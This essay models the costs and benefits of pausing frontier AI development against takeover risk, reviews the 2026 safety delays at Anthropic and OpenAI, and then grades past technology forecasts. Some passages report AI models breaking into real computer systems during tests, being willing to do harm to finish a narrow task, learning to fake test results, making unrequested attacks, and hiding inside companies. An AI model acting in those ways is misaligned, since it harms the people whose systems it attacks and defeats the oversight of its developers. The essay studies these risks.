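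Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both that the hazard for the whole industry will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival doesn't overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the permitted level. Reducing it to that level takes 5.8 halvings, each of which takes about 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research. The total is at least 17.2 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit.

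The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. That may not be enough, because the company also has to build the models and safety research may be less productive than Gan assumes. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, the company could not keep both promises under any rule, even if it spent all 30 months on safety research.

Gan then tests a policy that works if safety research is somewhat more productive. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't improve its models. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of it a year earlier takes only an eighth. The company then follows its original development path a year late and puts the remaining computing power into safety. If safety research is 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the company barely keeps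 both promises, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. At the assumed productivity, the chance is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

Gan doesn't claim this is the best possible policy. Another rule might work when safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed, but nobody has found one or shown that none exists.

The cap on hazard also gives only weak protection by itself. A company that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The policy is much safer only because it keeps the hazard far below the cap until near the end.

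### Where the inputs come from

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from AI Futures Project, supposes that going at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a good system of outside risk assessment could lower that risk to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is.

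Gan is clear that the 75 and 40 percent figures are judgments, not estimates, but uses them to work out how productive safety research is. Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause, then calculates how much safety research would have to achieve each month to produce it. The model therefore can't be evidence that an extra year makes AI safer, because it starts by assuming that a year helps a great deal.

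If the same pause lowered the risk only to 60 percent, a less optimistic assumption, safety research would be about 42 percent as productive according to Gan's equation. It would then no longer be possible to keep both promises under any rule.

The model also works for someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous. Gan mentions a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. If every hazard were scaled down proportionally so that full speed carried a 25 percent risk, the policy that leaves an 8 percent risk would leave about 2 percent, and the same delay would save fewer lives.

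### When safety research achieves nothing

Gan also calculates what would happen if people learned nothing from safety research. In that case, a rule that left only 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research would stretch the 18 months to 30 months and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that made companies do their AI research with older models would raise the chance by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

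The reasoning follows Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2026 work on growth and risk, which, as Gan describes it, also separates state risk from step risk. Based on this distinction alone, a society with dangerous technology should hurry through the dangerous stage. Gan reaches a different conclusion by adding to the model a stock of safety knowledge that grows while society waits.

A pause at the very start is an exception. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause then lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Waiting is fairly safe with the first models, and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the more dangerous levels faster.

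The compute overhang, which many people give as a reason not to pause, makes the pause safer in this model because a given gain in capability is assumed to be equally risky whether it takes a week or a year. That assumption seems too optimistic, since a company that makes the gain in a week has less chance to notice trouble halfway through. Gan accepts that catching up after a pause could add risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

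### At which stage a month is worth most

A month's pause reduces the hazard still to come but adds a month with the current model. If each month of research removes a fraction m of later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of waiting for a month, then a short pause saves roughly

m × A − w

for each month it lasts. Gan credits this condition to Damon Binder and to Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

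At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the total hazard by about 0.117. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent. The benefit shrinks as development continues, and after month 15.9 a pause increases the total hazard. By then the current model is itself very dangerous, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Christiano's fear of holding on to a very powerful model that thieves might steal is a concrete example of this problem.

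The AI Futures Project draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. It cares most about slowing down late, when going too fast is riskier and smarter models can help with alignment and governance. Amodei makes the related argument that safety researchers could do little with the models of 2023. According to Gan, a later pause can also be worth more in Bostrom's model with several phases.

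Gan tests the disagreement by varying when a 12-month pause starts. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, it is still best to pause at the start, because knowledge gained early makes more of the later development safer. If productivity stays the same but half of what people learn from the first models no longer applies to the last ones, the best time to start is month 2, though waiting until then gains almost nothing. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge stops applying, the best time is month 9. A pause then lowers the risk from 75 percent to 27 percent, while an immediate one would lower it to 30 percent.

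In these examples, whether the company pauses matters much more than whether it pauses in month 0 or month 9. But all of them assume that at least half of what is learned early still applies later. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the most important lessons to fail just when AI becomes able to defeat humanity. If they are right, a year of research on weak models could add almost nothing to safety, however productive it looked at the time.

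Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks the extra investment needed to build AI safely, which he calls the safety tax, will depend on how capable the AI is. It would be low for the first human-level AI, because such systems would have few ways to do irreparable damage, and highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent AI. It would fall again for much stronger systems, because by then researchers, with AI's help, would have worked out the general theory of how to build safe minds.

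The peak comes in the middle partly because AI may learn to do capability research, which is easier to score, before it can do safety research as well. During that period, developers have the least safety work relative to other work, even though they need it most. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, which also relies on companies watching for AI systems that hide inside them. The July attack gives some reason to doubt that companies would notice such systems in time.

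If he is right, the most valuable months are those in which developers would otherwise rush into mild superintelligence. Earlier months are still useful for building tools that researchers will need then, and for political work, because a government that suddenly needs a treaty can't negotiate one in a few weeks. He would also speed up uses of AI that help people coordinate or do safety research, which could lower the peak without slowing anything down.

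### What delay costs

Slowing down deprives people of some of the benefits of better models. In Gan's scenario, the policy that leaves an 8 percent risk gives customers nothing for 30 months, and they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the policy with the smallest loss to customers stops capability research for only 7.5 months, and they lose 4.1 percent. That version also leaves an 8 percent risk, while the stricter policy would leave a 2 percent risk at that productivity.

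These figures leave out lives that AI might save. Bostrom's paper considers timing from the point of view of people alive now, for whom delay can be fatal. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 30 million lives. Each percentage point of risk that everyone dies equals about 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered that risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

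A year's delay that is used well easily passes this test if the risk is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent. If the risk is only 1 percent and the delay would remove a tenth of it, the delay would save 8 million lives and lose 30 million. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger, because extinction would prevent them from existing. But people who disagree about slowing down may agree about ethics and differ only over how large the risk is and how much a year's delay would reduce it.

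### Rival companies and rival countries

A company might choose not to take more time even if doing so would make its AI much safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each gain by arriving first but suffer only part of the danger that their speed adds. When each company chooses its own speed, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk. If a common rule set the speed that was best for all three together, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent.

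The companies would therefore do best as a group by going almost four times as slowly. In the model, the contest for first place explains most of the gap, partly because Gan assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, then set how strongly they care about winning to match. The model shows that competition can prevent companies from taking a precaution with little downside, but it doesn't measure how much real companies would slow down if the race ended.

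Gan's model also suggests that spending rules are a weak substitute for a speed limit. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, while they continue to race, lowers the risk only from 75 percent to about 54 percent. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

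A speed limit can add less time than it appears to. Halving the share of computing power that a company uses for capability research delays the end of the scenario only from month 18 to about month 22. The delay is short because the company keeps getting more chips, and because in this model halving the computing power for research slows the research by only about 30 percent.

More chips also make a pause between countries harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81 percent of its progress had come from the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. If both stop, each must worry that the other will secretly restart. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the agreement has lasted, the faster a country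 that cheats could catch up. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to close the gap.

Each country then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because the pause is worth more to them. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

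Gan had to assume how much each country values winning and how much monitoring costs, so these dates are only illustrative. Still, a pause of about two years would roughly match the one or two extra years Amodei wants. It would be much shorter than the five-year pause in one of the AI Futures Project's plans, or the decades MIRI thinks alignment may need. To pause for that long, countries would have to find cheaper ways to monitor each other or also limit the growth of computing power.

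### What the delays of 2026 achieved

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The best available evidence is what companies did when they gave themselves extra time.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model is the clearest case. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

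Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing outside software with its own. Before using major new algorithms in training, it is checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

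The security work has produced results that people can count, though Anthropic probably fixed some of those 18,000 issues before the delay began. Fixing a flaw also helps against any attacker, human or AI, so this progress doesn't depend on solving alignment. But the count doesn't show how many serious flaws remain, and one may be enough for a thief.

The delay's effect on alignment is harder to judge. Anthropic is improving the environments in which it trains its models by trial and error. It makes sense to do this before training, because a model that is rewarded for faking a test result learns to fake results, and developers then have to train the habit out. But nobody can yet say how much safer these repairs and the staff moves will make the next model.

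By a rough estimate using Gan's assumed rate, six weeks of safety research at the usual share would remove about 11 percent of later hazard, lowering a 75 percent risk to about 71 percent. The extra 100 people should help, but no plausible number of added people would accomplish as much in six weeks as a year or two of research would.

An earlier case is less encouraging. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during three tests, because an outside evaluator's badly configured environment had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment faults. The models reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

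Anthropic had already described both alignment faults in earlier system cards, but its models still acted on them when a test environment let them reach the internet. A bad network setting, by contrast, may take an afternoon to correct. This suggests that an extra month improves security much more than alignment.

It is also unclear what OpenAI gained from its pauses in September. Its own researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before it halted the release, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The later release of GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI used the time to fix the fault. It would be better evidence if GPT-6.2 Astra made unrequested attacks much less often than GPT-6 Astra did in the UK's simulated networks, provided it didn't recognise the test.

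Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause reduces the state hazard from criminals who might misuse them. It does less to reduce the dangers that appeared in July, when models caused trouble in tests, before any customer was involved.

### Whether outsiders can check

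A company can announce a delay it would have taken anyway. Below StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter asks whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it normally would. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

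Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a disaster. But the rise doesn't settle the matter either, because investors may have thought the delay would cost little or liked something else in the news.

Embedded evaluators, who have now begun work at Anthropic, could answer the commenter's question. They could look at old training schedules to see whether the company had planned to start in November, and check that its chips weren't running a large pretraining job in December.

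Checking that the company used the time for safety is harder. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know far more than regulators and most projects involve some of both. So it proposes that companies publish nearly all the code and results produced with the computing power they set aside for safety. A company that secretly used that computing power to improve its models would bear the full expense, while its competitors would also benefit from the published work. The portion of computing power set aside could start at about 5 percent and rise to 25 percent if the system worked.

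But a company that has to publish everything may keep its newest methods out of its safety experiments so competitors can't copy them. The published research would then be about models unlike the ones that matter most. The group would let outside auditors approve exceptions, but this requires some of the judgment that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

Even perfect records of how a company spent its time wouldn't show how much safer its models had become. The AI Futures Project would prefer to have several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the risk from each company over the coming months. The government would then set a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group points out that this limit is far higher than the one in aviation, where US regulators allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

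Aviation regulators can use records of past failures to judge whether an aircraft meets its risk limit, but AI assessors would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. They would be assessing models that change every few months, while companies pressed them for low estimates. A company could also meet a monthly limit by closely monitoring its current models while neglecting the slower research that would make models safe several generations later. The AI Futures Project concedes that its system may not reward that research enough.

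## What forecasters of the 1990s got right and wrong

Estimating the risk from future AI means forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet. Forecasts whose dates have passed give some idea of how well people do this. The 1990s are a good decade to check because several authors predicted when machines would be as intelligent as people, while other well-informed authors argued that the internet would disappoint.

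### Kurzweil's books

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, says he also foresaw a worldwide communication network in the 1990s and predicted that decentralised communication would sweep away the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but very few of its citizens had used a computer network by then, so his prediction of the collapse was more accurate than his explanation for it.

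Forecasts about chess were easy to grade and could draw on a long trend. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that chess programs went from dreadful play to world champion in forty years, largely because they came to examine ten million times as many sequences of moves. Someone who extended that trend in the 1980s could have come close to predicting the year a program would beat the world champion without knowing how Deep Blue would work.

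Kurzweil did worse on physical limits. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu quotes Kurzweil's 1990 argument that computing could keep growing because chips used insignificant amounts of electricity. A large AI data centre now needs as much electricity as a city.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. For 2009 he expected portable computers without keyboards, telephones that translate, and computers in clothing and jewellery. He wrongly expected that by 2019 phone calls would have three-dimensional images so realistic that they could make people think the other person was in the room. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, were out of fashion when he was writing, but he expected them to be widely used. He also expected people to protect themselves with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded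 almost everything they did.

Kurzweil's most precise prediction for 2019 was that an affordable machine would do 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple desktop costing over $10,000 that could do 11 trillion. Kurzweil's figure was about 1,800 times too high, or nearly 11 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, he was about 22 years early.

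### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good had thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody had built one by the time the century ended.

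Vinge's thirty-year forecast period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Whether he was wrong depends on which version of his prediction one uses. In the abstract, he predicts only the means to create superhuman intelligence, and a generous reader could say that the chips and methods of 2023 were those means. Later in the essay, he predicts that superhuman intelligence itself will be created within thirty years. That prediction failed, since GPT-4 was not superhuman in most respects, though his outer limit of 2030 is still four years away.

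He based the forecast largely on trends in hardware, but nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. He describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's computing power, while others thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes 15 years to close and the second takes 50. People who agreed on how fast chips would improve could therefore differ by 35 years on when AI would arrive.

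Vinge also wrote that his prediction could fail if chips became too complex to design. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up". The speed of single processors did nearly level off around 2005, mainly because of heat, but engineers put more processors on each chip, which turned out to suit neural networks very well. So part of the slowdown he described happened without the failure he expected to follow.

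### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain. He started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

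Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of about 3 trillion instructions a second, or one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equally good, Kasparov must have used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth if the estimate was right. Moravec found that plausible, but the check is weak because one tenth or one three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

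Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 money, that does roughly 83 trillion calculations a second. The buyer still needs a computer to put it in, and one of those calculations isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the result is close for a forecast made 24 years earlier. Moravec noted in *Rise of the Robots* that a $1,600 laptop of the time could do more than 500 million instructions a second. Going from 500 million to 83 trillion at the same sticker price takes about 17 doublings, or one about every 16 months.

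Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, so the same graphics card nearly meets Moravec's forecast but falls far short of Kurzweil's. Nobody has established which estimate is more accurate.

Moravec's dates had changed a lot before then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying 20 years, if people worked as hard on it as weapons laboratories did. Nobody funded either effort. In the mid-1980s he based his forecast on the falling cost of computing instead of a big project, which gave him 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 machine. He later raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but computing costs had fallen faster than he expected, so he still arrived at about 2030, now for a $1,000 machine.

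Moravec was much less accurate about who would use the hardware. In a 1998 paper, he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when human labor was so cheap, so AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. Instead, companies built far more expensive machines for AI, because they can train a model once and sell its services to millions of people. Moravec anticipated most of this idea in the same paper, where he expected large computers at a factory to train programs that cheaper robots would then copy.

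He also compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was already under water and chess was next, while movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks. He was right that physical skills would come late, since robots still struggle to tidy a kitchen. But he also expected fluent conversation to come near the end, and language models can already do it. He didn't expect machines to begin rivalling human intelligence until 2050, about 20 years after the hardware was affordable.

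### Two failed dismissals and a machine nobody has built

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll argued in *Newsweek* that the internet would disappoint. He had been online for two decades and was well known for tracking down a hacker. He thought no online database would replace the daily newspaper and no computer network would change how government works. He dismissed the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, because his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

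Stoll had good reasons for his doubts. The internet of 1995 had no trustworthy way to pay and no salespeople, and a simple search for the date of a battle returned many useless files. But anyone who fixed one of those problems stood to make a fortune. Amazon began selling books online that July, and *Newsweek* itself stopped printing at the end of 2012, though it later resumed. Stoll's complaint that nobody edits or checks what people post online has held up better.

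Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, predicted in a December 1995 column that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996, partly because traffic was growing too fast for the network to carry. There were serious failures that year, including a 19-hour breakdown at America Online in August, but the internet did not collapse. Metcalfe had promised to eat his words if he was wrong, and in 1997 he blended the column with some liquid and drank it in front of a conference audience. He had extended the trend in demand but had not accounted for companies' response, which was to keep adding capacity as traffic grew.

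Bold forecasts failed too. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines that would build almost anything by positioning molecules one at a time. Because they could also copy themselves, manufacturing would become extremely cheap. In a 1995 *Wired* poll, he predicted that the first assembler would be built in 2015, but nobody has built one. Three chemists won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for making simple molecular machines, but these are nothing like a general-purpose factory. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could never work, because their fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his design didn't need such fingers.

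Drexler may still be right that physics allows assemblers, but his argument doesn't show when anyone will build them. He had no record of steadily improving assemblers to extrapolate from, whereas Moravec had almost a century of data on the cost of computing.

### Grading Kurzweil's lists

Kurzweil's lists of predictions are long enough to score, and several people have tried. Kurzweil himself was the first. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

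Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) gives much lower scores. Armstrong divided the same list into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers worked with him directly, and another group graded the list through Youtopia, a website that gives volunteers points for good works. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals. In the table, "right" includes essentially correct and weakly true, and "wrong" includes weakly false.

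| Grader | Year predicted | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil had an interest in scoring his own forecasts highly. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his enterprises, including a university he co-founded that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision. But other futurists who graded their own forecasts also did well. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reports that one rated 66 percent of his forecasts from the 1990s as correct and a further 22 percent as essentially correct.

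Much of the gap comes from different readings of the same wording. For example, Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as true because people carried smartphones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. A volunteer who agrees that people did this, but thinks "embedded" means sewn in, would mark the prediction false.

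Kurzweil's prediction about translating telephones is harder to defend. The book said that people would commonly use them for many pairs of languages. In his own review, Kurzweil points to several apps that could translate speech by the end of 2009, but these show only that the technology existed. The prediction would be close to true today, so a grader also has to decide how much credit to give it for being a decade early.

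The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for predicting that local roads would change little. Splitting can also lower his score. If he gets six unrelated predictions right and four wrong because of a single mistake, he scores 60 percent when the four count separately and 86 percent when they count as one.

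Strict graders may also require every part of a prediction to be true. If a prediction has five independent parts, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, all five will come true only about 33 percent of the time. Luu gives Kurzweil 7 percent, based on a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia. That score is hard to compare with Armstrong's 42 percent because both the list and the grader are different.

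Nobody knows what score a forecaster should get. Armstrong thinks even 30 percent is much better than chance for predictions this specific, but there is no obvious way to work out what chance would give. Scores also depend on how easy the predictions are, and a forecaster who predicted only that the sun would rise would score 100 percent. The scores for 2009 and 2019 are a little easier to compare with each other, since the same man made both lists in the same book and similar volunteers graded them. The share of correct predictions fell from 42 percent at ten years ahead to 24 percent at twenty.

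### Studies of other forecasters

Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and he is unusually confident. In a 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala separated dated predictions of AI from other kinds, such as plans for how to build it. They collected 95 dated predictions, which most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates were similar to those given by non-experts and by people whose predictions had already failed.

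*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in detail, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. The organisers had thought that about ten scientists could make a significant advance on some of the main problems in one summer.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of forecasters who had not been selected for accuracy. He asked Arb Research to grade predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their novels. Arb searched about a third of that non-fiction. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that, excluding ambiguous predictions, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. Most of the predictions were for at least 30 years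 ahead.

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

Karnofsky considers this record mediocre but far from hopeless. The predictions were offhand remarks by novelists, and he thinks today's AI forecasters put much more effort into theirs. Even if they do no better than Asimov, a difficult prediction with a 50 percent chance of being right is worth taking seriously when it concerns the fate of humanity.

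Luu disagrees. He graded futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that none had a good record. Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. In Luu's view, they applied one big idea, such as exponential growth or quantum mechanics, to subjects they knew only superficially, and they rarely studied their own mistakes. The people he found more accurate, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at 50 percent, knew their field in detail. Luu admits that he picked these people from memory, which could bias the comparison. He also thinks the futurists' poor record is a reason to doubt current attempts to predict the far future, as *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* explains.

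Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they judge forecasts by different standards. Karnofsky needs forecasts to be right often enough that people shouldn't ignore them, while Luu wants to know whether a method works. A method that fails half the time could satisfy Karnofsky, but it would be a poor basis for a plan that works only if the forecast is right.

Forecasters can also be overconfident. About 45 percent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, came true. Muehlhauser examined the book in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), and according to Karnofsky, he interprets Kahn and Wiener as having been 90 to 95 percent sure of their forecasts. If that interpretation is right, they were wildly overconfident, but someone who had treated each forecast as a coin flip would have done reasonably well.

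### Whether people forecast hardware better than habits

Moravec was nearly right about the cost of computing but wrong about who would pay for it. Stoll knew the internet well but misjudged what people would do with it. *Futurism's Track Record* covers many old forecasts and gives a similar impression. Futurists were fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, but they expected it too soon and had little idea of its long-term social effects.

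Arb's figures allow a rough test because they separate predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group's figures from the totals gives the figures for the second.

| Author | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
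| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 right (51%) | 61 of 173 right (35%) |

All three did better on technology alone. The grades are somewhat subjective, though. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade one of Asimov's articles, and it agreed with Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found. Many of the predictions are about space travel, so they don't show how well people forecast computers. Most had no date, so the table doesn't show how well the three authors predicted timing.

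Kurzweil's record goes against the pattern. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observes that Kurzweil tended to expect too much of hardware and biology, and did better on software. He expected computer chips to be made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they are still made of silicon. Speech recognition and translation apps arrived as he predicted, though some only just met his deadline. The commenter doubts that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating trends in the methods of the time.

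Luu's explanation is that Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to keep rising and selected data that supported this. Semiconductor engineers already expected trouble, and Luu says professors were teaching undergraduates about it. Kurzweil also applied the idea to life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu says it was then rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, much of it because fewer people were dying young.

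Forecasters did well when they extended a long, measured trend at roughly its existing rate, and badly when they assumed it would accelerate or applied it to something nobody had measured. This lesson is better supported than the broader claim that people forecast hardware well. METR's time horizons are a measured trend, but they go back only to 2019, whereas Moravec had data going back to 1900. The prediction that AI progress will keep accelerating is more like Kurzweil's prediction about chips, but it has the advantage that evaluators can now try to measure AI's contribution to AI research.

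The dates in these forecasts deserve more suspicion than the direction of change they predicted. Some of Armstrong's readers suggested that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but expected it to take half as long as it does. If so, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2039. But most of them stay true once they come true, so his score will probably rise whether or not he had any insight. Some also came true by accident. He predicted that most meetings and most teaching would be remote by 2019, which was false until the pandemic closed offices and schools the following year.

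### Which forecasts people remember

Any pattern in famous forecasts may come from how they became famous. Suppose 1,000 people each make a bold prediction with a 5 percent chance of coming true. Fifty are right and 950 are wrong. If people remember one in five of the successes but only one in a hundred of the failures, they remember about 10 of each. The forecasters then seem to have been right about half the time instead of 5 percent of the time.

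The opposite bias affects dismissals. People still quote Stoll and Metcalfe because their mistakes are funny. Few quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in the 1960s that the AI methods of his day would soon run into trouble, and was largely right about the following decade. Someone who said in 1995 that there would be no molecular assemblers by 2015 was also right, but people rarely mention predictions like that. A collection of foolish remarks about the internet therefore can't show how often sceptics are wrong.

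Karnofsky's choice of novelists avoids some of this selection bias, since they didn't become famous for accurate forecasts. But there were many science writers in the 1960s, and the ones whose ideas about the future seemed sillier every year may have gone out of print.

The trends themselves are also a selected group. People study the forecasts of cheaper computing because computing kept getting cheaper. The speed of passenger aircraft rose from about 100 miles an hour to nearly 600 in the four decades before 1960, and has stayed about the same since. An equally careful forecaster in 1960 could have plotted that rise and concluded that ordinary travellers would soon fly much faster than sound. Concorde did carry passengers at such speeds for 27 years, but most travellers could not afford the fare.

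## When "science fiction" is a fair objection to a forecast

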